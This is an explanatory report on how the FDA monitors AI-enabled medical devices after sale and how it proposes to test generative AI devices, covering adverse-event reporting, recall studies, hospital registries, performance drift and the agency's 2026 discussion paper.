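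The central argument doesn't depend much on those preprints, because it describes a worse form of the problem with reusing a test set. Testing the chosen version on fresh cases shows whether it scored well by luck, but it doesn't reveal a judge's blind spot, because the same judge will miss the same kind of error in the new cases. A more serious objection is that a maker that updates its software every month would need clinicians to review each update, which could remove much of the speed that a PCCP offers. Requiring less evidence for lower-risk changes reduces that burden, but someone still has to decide which changes are low-risk, and the maker has an interest in the answer.

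## What does monitoring after sale detect?

Monitoring of medical devices after sale mostly detects faults that somebody notices at once, such as a scanner that stops or an image filed under the wrong patient. It rarely detects wrong readings, the errors that matter most for diagnostic software.

| Channel | Who acts | What prompts it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Makers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | A death, a serious injury or, for makers and importers, a dangerous malfunction | Errors that nobody connects with the device |
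| Voluntary reports | Clinicians, patients and anyone else | The person's own decision to write | Most events |
| Recalls | Usually the maker | A defect that violates the law | Errors within the accuracy stated on the label |
| Ordered studies | The maker, on the FDA's order | The FDA's concern about a device | Every device without an order |
| Hospital checks and registries | Hospitals | The hospital's own choice | Rare diseases, and errors the radiologist shares |

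### Who has to report what

Reports from the first two channels go into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, which the public can search. The FDA receives several hundred thousand reports a year on devices of all kinds, according to openFDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient facilities to report any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. They report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent it. Hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

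Makers must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Under the current rule, reproduced in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, they have 30 calendar days to report an event after learning of it "from any source". A radiologist's complaint to a company's help line can therefore start the 30-day period. Makers must also investigate the cause of the event.

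Physicians' offices have no duty to report adverse events. This exempts many of the primary care practices that use software such as IDx-DR, where no specialist checks the result.

Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to study certain Class II and III devices after they go on sale, including those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. The statute reserves the term "postmarket surveillance" for these studies, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The FDA can separately require further study as a condition of premarket approval, but only two of the 903 AI devices that Windecker and colleagues examined had received that type of approval.

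### Why a missed diagnosis rarely becomes a report

Detection software might fail to mark a cancer on a mammogram that the radiologist also misses, and the woman might find a lump 14 months later. For the miss to be reported, someone has to go back to the old mammogram, see that the cancer was visible, find out what the software marked, and consider the delay a device problem as well as a human oversight. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a protocol for a systematic review, lists the usual reasons device events go unreported: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where people generally don't report such events.

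The legal definition of a malfunction also hinders monitoring. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications, including the claims on its label. If the label gives a sensitivity of 90%, the software is expected to miss one cancer in ten, so no single miss shows that it has malfunctioned.

The definition of a reportable injury is wider, because it covers any injury in which a device may have been a factor, including through user error. Under a strict reading, every delayed cancer diagnosis could be reported. If software with 90% sensitivity analyzed a million mammograms, and five in every 1,000 showed cancer, it would leave about 500 cancers unmarked. Radiologists would find some of those anyway, but the rest would still far outnumber the cases that hospitals and manufacturers report.

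*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with software that estimates probabilities. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, nobody can tell from that case whether the program was wrong. Poor calibration becomes visible only across many patients, so reports on individual patients will not reveal it. These reports also will not reveal software that is merely useless, because doctors who find a triage program unhelpful will probably ignore it without telling anyone.

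Missed diagnoses do reach the database when harm follows quickly and someone based a decision on the device's result. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who had a negative result from HeartFlow Analysis, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been a false negative. HeartFlow reported an injury, although after investigating it blamed one of its analysts and not the software.

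### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance. Two products account for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but its breakdown does not support this, because the four most-reported product types together account for only 82%.

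The FDA uses six product codes for radiology software that detects, diagnoses or triages. Only two reports fall under any of these codes, both for triage software. Some reports may be missing because they lacked a clearance number, and the sample excluded mammography products with premarket approval. Even so, two reports in 14 years cannot reflect how often such software is wrong.

The reports also often lack basic information. The date of the event is missing from 32% of reports on AI devices, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None includes the location. Two reports are classed as deaths, but in both the maker recorded that the death was unrelated to the device. Several reported malfunctions turned out to be user errors, such as a glucose test with an expired strip.

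In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) tried to separate problems with the AI from other faults in 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. Of these, 108 (25%) were potentially related to AI, and another 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to tell.

Reuters found a similar pattern in a larger set of reports. According to its article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 concerned devices on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of those mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

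Reuters' main example is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

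The rise cannot settle the question, because nobody outside the company knows how many operations used the system before and after the change, and lawsuits can prompt people to report. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that MAUDE reports are not meant for calculating how often a device fails, tracking changes over time or comparing devices, partly because the database lacks information on how often each device is used. The reports can show that a kind of failure is possible, and those on TruDi give good reason for a proper investigation.

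### Recalls and missing clinical studies

In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that the FDA considers in violation of the law. Companies nearly always act voluntarily, though the FDA can order a recall if a company refuses and health is at risk. A correction may be a software update, so a recalled device often stays in use.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of recalls of AI devices. The team, which included Windecker, looked up the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had audited. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers had published through regulators in 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%) by the end of August 2024. The median recall came 458 days after authorization, and the middle half came between 263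 and 1,092 days after.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents state there was no clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Documents describe a clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Documents do not mention whether there was one | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Problem reported in both databases | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |
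| Problem in European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
| Problem in MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| No problem in either database | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Neither database held any report or notice for 826 devices (91%), including 22 of the 43 that companies later recalled. Ren and colleagues matched records by maker and device name, so they may have missed some.

The paper's main finding is that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Before any adjustment, devices without a documented study had almost three times the recall rate of those with one. But the groups differ in other ways, so the researchers also estimated a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of recall at any given time after allowing for other characteristics. Devices with missing study information had an estimated recall rate 39% higher (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% credible interval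 0.84 to 3.52). The interval includes 1, or no difference, as well as somewhat lower rates.

Ren and colleagues counted this as evidence because they accepted any association that had at least an 80% probability, under their model, of running in one direction. This loose standard leaves up to a one in five chance that the association runs the other way. In a simple analysis, a characteristic with no effect would pass about 40% of the time, because it can pass in either direction. Their method pulls weak effects toward zero, which lowers that figure, but they tested more than 30 characteristics on only 43 recalls.

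After adjustment, the model's estimate of recall risk for a typical radiology device depends little on whether the device had a clinical study. For one that combines hardware and software and has no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information is missing. Each estimate's interval runs from under 2% to more than 12%.

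Only two associations in the study have intervals that exclude 1. Products that combine software with hardware have a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66), and devices that appear only in the European notices have one of 4.28 (1.01 to 13.10). The second interval barely excludes 1, and the association is partly circular. Makers publish these notices to announce corrective actions, so a notice and a recall can be two records of the same event. The study also recorded only whether a problem had ever been reported, not whether the report came before the recall.

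Among the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reported use problems, meaning that people used the device differently from what its maker expected. This was the most commonly reported type, but 11 devices had reports of software problems and 10 had reports of wrong or unexpected output, so the order could easily be chance. According to the paper's summary, use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls", but a report of a use problem does not show that the problem caused the recall.

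### Four counts of recalls

Three other studies analyze recalls of devices on the FDA's AI list.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer et al., 2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain et al., 2025) covered devices authorized through July 2023. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng et al., 2025) compared AI devices with all other devices with 510(k) clearance.

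| Study | Devices examined | Recalls found | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices | Use problems, reported for 12 devices |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 182 recalls of 60 devices | Diagnostic or measurement errors, 109 recalls |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 113 recalls of 40 devices | Software issues, 85 recalls |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 recalls | Software design, 68 recalls |

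The four studies report different leading problems because they classify different things. Chen and colleagues used the root cause recorded for each recall, which comes mainly from the maker's own investigation. Software design was the recorded cause of 42% of AI device recalls, compared with 7% for 510(k) devices in general, and use error was the recorded cause of only two of the 162. This counts against the idea that use problems trigger most recalls. But the makers were still investigating another 37, and a company may find it easier to record a design fault it can fix than a problem with how customers use the device.

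Lee and colleagues report a stronger link between missing evidence and recalls than Ren and colleagues do. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Their analysis adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware, which was the strongest factor in the Ren study. A CT scanner with an AI feature may reach the market on laboratory tests and later be recalled for a mechanical fault, which would link missing clinical studies with recalls even if the AI worked perfectly. The two studies also use versions of the same FDA list, so they cannot independently confirm each other.

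Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Timing probably explains some of this difference, because a device cleared in 2023 could only have had an early recall by November 2024. Even after allowing for differences in follow-up, 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. But large companies make most of the scanners and have more staff to handle complaints, and either fact could also explain the difference.

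### Why recall rates are a poor measure of accuracy

Most of the recall reasons that Lin and colleagues list are not about diagnosis. They include lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, a cracked probe handle, a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, and software that could open another patient's images. One of the 40 recalled devices was listed for software with low sensitivity, and two for faulty test chemicals that had produced false results. Lee and colleagues' category of "diagnostic or measurement errors" is much larger, but it probably includes faults such as flipped images and wrong dose calculations.

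A hospital that chose software by its recall history could buy the worse detector. Suppose one lung-nodule program finds 95% of nodules, but its maker recalls it because a rare bug attaches results to the wrong patient. Another program finds only 75% but is never recalled, because its label accurately states that figure.

A company that tests its product carefully after sale will also find more faults to correct than one that doesn't, so the number of recalls partly measures diligence. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their counts miss some corrections. And a product that few hospitals use may not have been used on the cases where it fails.

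The evidence against the older mammography software likewise came largely from studies that used cancer registries, not from recall records.

### How many exams a hospital needs

A hospital could measure accuracy itself, but for rare diseases it will seldom have enough cases. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the number of patients with the disease has to be:

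cases needed = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

At five cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms, 138 cancers correspond to roughly 27,700 exams. The table assumes a hospital that runs the software on 10,000 exams a year.

| Patients with the disease | Exams needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,400 | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 13,800 | 17 months |
| 5 in 1,000 | 27,700 | 2 years and 9 months |

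After nearly three years, the maker may have updated the software and the hospital may have replaced its scanners, so the estimate would describe a combination no longer in use. To get the same estimate for a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, the hospital would need ten times as long. It would also have to find the cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed, which usually means waiting a year or more and checking other hospitals' records.

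A large fall in sensitivity is only a little easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 90% to 80%, the hospital would need to see about 85 cancers, which would take about 17,000 exams.

False alarms are much quicker to measure, because nearly every patient is healthy. If the software normally flags 10% of mammograms and starts flagging 15% after a change of scanner, the difference will be obvious within 1,000 exams. Many hospitals could run such a check cheaply, but it can miss a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the software began missing half the cancers it used to find, so that sensitivity fell from 90% to 45%, while false alarms stayed the same. In 10,000 mammograms, the number of flagged exams would fall from about 1,040 to about 1,018, which is well within random variation.

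### A national registry

Hospitals that run the same version of the software can make up for the shortage of cases by pooling them. Ten such hospitals, each performing 10,000 mammograms a year, would see 138 cancers in about three months.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry called Assess-AI that pools results on imaging software. According to the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a hospital submits the software's results, details of the scan, patient demographics and the radiologist's report, with names removed. A large language model reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry then calculates how often the software and the report agree, and compares the hospital with similar ones and with national figures. The registry issues a separate report for each algorithm and updates it monthly, according to the *Assess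 AI Report User Guide*. Fees run from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the hospital's size, plus a one-time charge of $500.

The ACR calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist checks it and the model can make mistakes. A more basic limit, shared with the Emory study of brain bleeds, is that the registry measures agreement with the radiologist, so it overlooks a bleed that both the radiologist and the software miss. It correctly counts a disagreement when only the software misses a bleed, so a fall in the software's sensitivity should show up as long as radiologists keep reading independently.

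Over-reliance on the software would make its figures in a registry look better. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed came to reject far fewer of the software's positive findings. That change would look like an improvement in the software, even if the radiologists had simply stopped checking. A hospital could tell the difference only by having someone reread a sample of scans without the software's output.

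The American College of Radiology's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026) lists twelve uses that the registry covers, including brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs, spinal fractures and breast density. None is cancer detection. The omission makes sense for a system based on reports, since a report written on the day of the scan cannot show which cancers appeared later.

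Participation is voluntary, and hospitals have little financial reason to join. In a letter to the FDA about a petition for the agency to rely more on monitoring and less on review before sale, the American College of Radiology (2026) noted that providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. It expects most practices, especially small and community ones, to rely on the makers' assurances. The hospitals that monitor are therefore likely to be large ones with specialist staff, where a failing device would probably do the least harm.

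### Has monitoring caught performance drift?

Performance drift is a change in a device's accuracy over time as patients, equipment or medical practice change. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, for instance when a hospital starts to serve an older population. In concept drift, the relationship between the patient's data and the disease changes, so the same readings indicate a different likelihood of disease. MAUDE has no category for either cause.

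Hospitals have caught drift in software they ran, but few cases are documented, and the clearest ones don't involve FDA-authorized imaging devices. Health Imaging's *Addressing 'model drift' to recover AI performance* describes an institution that noticed declining accuracy in a model it had developed to find follow-up recommendations in radiology reports. Ronilda Lacson of Brigham and Women's Hospital and her colleagues reported the case in a radiology journal. Such a model is relatively easy to monitor because a person can check its output by reading the report, without a biopsy or a long wait.

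In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert after it began to give false warnings, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. COVID-19 had changed which patients were in the hospital and how their illness appeared in their records. The hospital's committee responsible for the software could act without waiting for the maker or the FDA. But the staff might not have noticed the drift if it had caused the alert to miss patients instead of setting off a flood of alarms.

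The ACR's registry comes closest to a working national program for monitoring authorized imaging software. Its 2026 announcement describes how hospitals can follow a tool's performance over time, but gives no example of a device whose decline the registry detected. Because the registry is new, this is only weak evidence against it. The recall studies also identify no case in which a maker recalled a device because its accuracy had drifted, although a recall attributed to "software design" could have been one.

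### The FDA's request for comment

In September 2025, after an advisory committee meeting on the subject in November 2024, the FDA asked the public how to better monitor AI-enabled devices after sale. The request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), covered which measures hospitals and companies use, which tools and data they rely on, what triggers further evaluation, how they define and respond to a decline in performance, and how users' behavior changes a device's performance. It also covered obstacles, incentives and privacy. The agency particularly wanted to hear about methods already in use at scale in clinical settings and supported by real-world evidence, which suggests that it did not know of many.

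The request stated that it was for discussion only and proposed no policy. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The American Medical Informatics Association (2025), a professional society, was among those that replied. The request has apparently not led to its own rule or guidance.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance is the more likely source of change. *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing AI in health care, quotes its statement that makers should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a law firm's summary (Yoo and Bailey, 2025), explains that a plan would describe how the maker collects data, looks for causes of performance changes, such as changes in input, and issues updates and corrections. A maker could present the plan in its submission as a risk control. Even in final form the guidance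 would not bind companies, but the agency can already require monitoring of a particular device type through special controls, as it did for Allix5.

Monitoring also requires FDA staff who can read the results, and the agency has lost many of them. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit that tests imaging software left or lost their jobs in 2025, and that the center that wrote digital health policy lost about a third of its staff of around 30. The imaging unit's work included checking whether a device's performance deteriorated over time. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and continues to recruit experts in the field.

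## How might the FDA test generative AI devices?

Most AI-enabled devices reach the market after tests that assume the software receives a known kind of input and researchers can mark its answer right or wrong. Both assumptions often fail for generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. A patient can type anything into a chatbot, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. In August 2026 the FDA published its first detailed ideas for testing such devices. These ideas borrow from how medicine assesses doctors.

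### Why a fixed sample is not enough

A few hundred CT scans from several hospitals can reasonably represent the scans that a lung-nodule detector will process. Conversations between patients and a generative AI device vary far more. If a patient could say any of ten meaningfully different things at each of six turns, a million conversations would be possible, and testing 1,000 of them would cover 0.1%.

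Even with low coverage, a random sample of real conversations would give a fair estimate of the average error rate. But few real conversations are available to sample before a device is sold, and the error rate can be high in rare, dangerous situations even when the average is low. A chatbot that answers 99% of questions well could still fail half of the people who are having a stroke.

A second problem is that a generative device can give different answers to the same question. If a chatbot gives an unsafe reply to a certain question 2% of the time, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a safe reply. A tester who asks ten times has an 18% chance of seeing an unsafe one, and a tester who asks 100 times has an 87% chance. A locked nodule detector normally returns the same marks for the same scan, so one run is enough.

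Marking is harder too, because free text has no single correct answer.

The FDA accepts much of this reasoning. According to the trade publication Digital Health Insights, the agency wrote that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, Eglovitch (2026) also reports that the agency thinks testing a representative sample may be impractical.

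### A paper for discussion

The FDA released the discussion paper on August 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. On its web page for the paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says the paper does not set out the evidence it will expect in future submissions. The paper also does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. A company that followed every suggestion would have no assurance that the FDA would accept the result.

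Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's paper in detail and quotes it often. Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for makers of generative AI devices, so it has an interest in the outcome. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper is 30 pages long and asks 26 questions, based on the principle that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

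### The risk grid

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first scale has four levels and rates how independently the function acts. The examples in the table are the FDA's, except for the insulin example, which is an illustration.

| How the function acts | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A cardiovascular risk score |
| Directs the user toward an action | Urging someone to seek emergency care |
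| Takes action under a clinician's supervision | Preparing an insulin order for a doctor to approve |
| Takes action on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

The second scale is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both scales. When the software only supplies information, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, but advice on adjusting basal (long-acting) insulin or on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high. Prescribing antibiotics for strep throat without a doctor ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one.

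The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The agency would also look at whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general facts about heartburn and end by telling someone with chest pain to wait until morning. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a harm.

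Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for clinicians. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients usually lack the expertise to recognize a mistake.

To see how the grid works, suppose a company builds a chatbot for adults with type 2 diabetes. It asks about blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms, then proposes a new insulin dose, which a nurse or doctor must approve before the patient sees it. The chatbot acts under supervision, the third of the four levels. Its errors could cause severe harm, because too much insulin can lead to seizures, coma or death. If clinicians instead received only a weekly summary after the doses had taken effect, the chatbot would be acting on its own, and its risk would be higher even with the same code.

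### Ten things to test

The FDA calls its approach competency-based. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, compares the first phase of the approach to a doctor's board exams and the second to supervised practice. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every possible case, so they test a range of skills, and the doctor is then observed at work.

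The first phase is benchmarking, which means many tests without patients. The company would test the finished product as it will be set up for users, not just the language model inside it. The paper describes ten elements in four groups, and a company would use those that fit its product's purpose and risk. The last column of the table adds possible tests for the insulin chatbot.

| Group | Element | What the FDA wants to probe | Possible test for the insulin chatbot |
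|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Time to escalation, false reassurance, needless alarm | Halfway through a chat about meals, the patient mentions sweating and confusion |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulation, gradual drift, refusing legitimate requests | The patient asks for a dose for a child |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence, failure to defer to a clinician | The patient's readings contradict the meter's |
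| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | The patient has started steroid tablets, which raise blood sugar |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on an answer too soon | High readings come from skipped doses that the patient hasn't mentioned |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Dosing by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values | The patient reads "8" from a meter that uses European units, which is 144 in American ones |
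| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, over-reliance | The patient repeats the dose back wrongly |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording, order of information, long conversations | The tester gives the same readings 100 times in different words |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | Speakers with different accents report the same reading |
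| Agentic | Planning and using tools | Tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions | The meter's connection fails and returns yesterday's readings |

The agentic group covers software that plans and carries out several steps on its own. The FDA does not propose a separate set of rules for this software, but asks whether it needs additional testing and oversight.

Companies would set their methods and pass marks in advance, as they do for other AI devices. Adjudicators independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model would grade the answers against rubrics that follow clinical guidelines or that experts have validated.

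The FDA also names three weaknesses of public benchmarks. Contamination occurs when a model has already seen the questions in its training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Saturation occurs when most models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. The questions may also not represent the patients or tasks the device will meet. A sealed set of new questions addresses contamination, at least until developers have used it several times, but it doesn't make the questions more representative.

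### Five ways to confirm the result

Benchmarking "may not fully establish" how a device performs in real clinical use, the FDA wrote. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on FDA Law Blog, likewise explains that benchmarks alone may miss problems. The second phase, clinical confirmation, could take any of five forms, which the paper lists in order of rising rigor and exposure of patients:

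1. Retrospective evaluation: the device answers real inputs from past patients, with artificial cases where data are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment: it runs in shadow mode.
3. Standardized patients: trained actors talk to it.
4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge its output on real cases, with or without knowing where the output came from.
5. Prospective study: in some cases, a randomized trial.

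The FDA suggests that a prospective study might not always be necessary. An IRB can usually approve the first three forms without any application to the FDA, so a company could collect much of this evidence quickly. The limits described earlier for tests on old data, shadow mode and actors also apply here.

A device that writes open-ended answers also needs a standard of comparison. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The second is easier to meet, since by definition about half of clinicians do better. It may be sensible for a service whose users would otherwise see no clinician, but it is weak for a hospital that already employs specialists.

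A company might first test the insulin chatbot on past clinic conversations and compare its proposed doses with those that specialists chose. It could then run the chatbot in shadow mode beside diabetes nurses, and have specialists grade both sets of proposals without knowing which were which. Given the chatbot's position on the grid, the FDA might well want a prospective study too. That study would probably need an approved IDE, because a wrong dose could seriously harm a participant.

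The FDA wants both phases because of the number of cases needed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations leads to a dangerous proposal, the company would need about 3,000 conversations with no dangerous proposals. A clinical study of 300 such conversations could only rule out rates above about 1 in 100. The company can easily run 3,000 conversations with simulated patients, but the result then applies only to simulated patients. The clinical study also has to test the nurses' supervision. If they approve nearly everything after a few months, the chatbot is in effect acting alone, and benchmarking its answers won't reveal that.

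### When a language model does the grading

AI judges could also grade the thousands of free-text answers that benchmarking produces. The FDA addresses this in one sentence, writing that its expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). On this view, a company could not let its own model or its supplier's model grade the device.

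Innolitics reads the sentence as written permission to use a language model as a judge if the model is independent and qualified. That reading gives a discussion paper too much weight, though the FDA evidently did not rule the idea out. The consultancy has been asking the agency to accept such judges since 2024. It suggests that people annotate 1,000 of 10,000 reports and use them to prepare a judge, which would then grade the rest.

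Whether 1,000 reports are enough depends on how common the important errors are. If 1% of reports contain a dangerous omission, the 1,000 would include about ten. Suppose the judge caught nine of the ten. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the company would not know whether the judge misses almost no dangerous reports or close to half. The company would do better to have experts write or collect several hundred reports with dangerous errors and test the judge on those.

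Using an independent judge model removes the company's influence over the grading, but the judge may share blind spots with the device's model because models from different companies learn from similar text. Clinicians have to regrade a sample of answers to find these blind spots, and the sample should include many answers that the judge passed.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many companies will build their devices on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company developed. IMDRF warned in its draft framework that the device maker may not control when the supplier changes the model.

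The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists contracts and technical controls among the possible mechanisms. A contract could require the supplier to give notice or keep an old version available. Another law firm's summary, Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, notes that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the maker's own. Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change.

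After the underlying model changes, the device maker could repeat the original benchmarks and compare the scores, possibly under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). This works only if the maker controls when the new version reaches patients. If the supplier replaces the old model directly, a nightly test finds a problem only after a day of use.

Device makers also know little about the models they buy. To address this, the FDA has proposed a foundation model device master file. The supplier would voluntarily send the agency confidential information on the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results across patient groups and its safeguards, along with the supplier's commitments to announce updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its submission with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster,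 compared it in MedTech Dive to a drug review in which the maker of a gel capsule tells the FDA about its ingredients without telling the drug company.

A master file would not authorize the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. The FDA concedes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics thinks that suppliers could attract device makers by being open. That seems plausible for a supplier that specializes in medicine, but less so for one that sells a general assistant to a billion people, because device makers are a small part of its market. The files would also be confidential, so a hospital choosing between two devices could not read the file for either.

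### What the FDA has authorized

Public sources conflict on whether any generative AI device has reached the market. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies the device as UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device.

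The FDA (2025) sent UpDoc its clearance letter on December 23, 2025. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the product as a "Calculator, Drug Dose". Its predicate is the d-Nav System, an older insulin calculator where patients type in their readings.

The FDA's records on the insulin software do not mention a language model. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" through which patients report readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and a separate clinical service. The software computes insulin instructions from a treatment plan that a clinician set up. The claim about language models comes from the company, which, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, announced on June 25, 2026 what it called the first cleared software with patient-facing large language models. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes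 the same split, in which a fixed algorithm determines the dose and the language model handles the conversation.

Both accounts can therefore be right. In a 2024 paper for its advisory committee, the FDA described a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative methods are integral to the output or function. If the agency regards UpDoc's language model as only a way of entering data, the device falls outside that description. This is an inference, because the department did not explain its count, and one could object that conversation is a large part of what the app does. On the available records, the FDA has cleared at least one device that contains a language model, if the company's description is accurate, but has not authorized any device whose medical output comes from one.

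The evidence behind UpDoc was also conventional. The company tested the software, its security and its usability, but did no clinical testing. The lack of clinical testing is easier to accept because the product has built-in limits. By default, a dose can change by no more than 20% at a time, and if a patient reports a symptom the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

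Those limits reduce the risk from the language model but don't remove it. If the conversation service recorded a reading of 150 as 250, the fixed algorithm would calculate the dose from the wrong number. The public documents don't state how often this happens. UpDoc's PCCP allows the company to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin without a new submission, but requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

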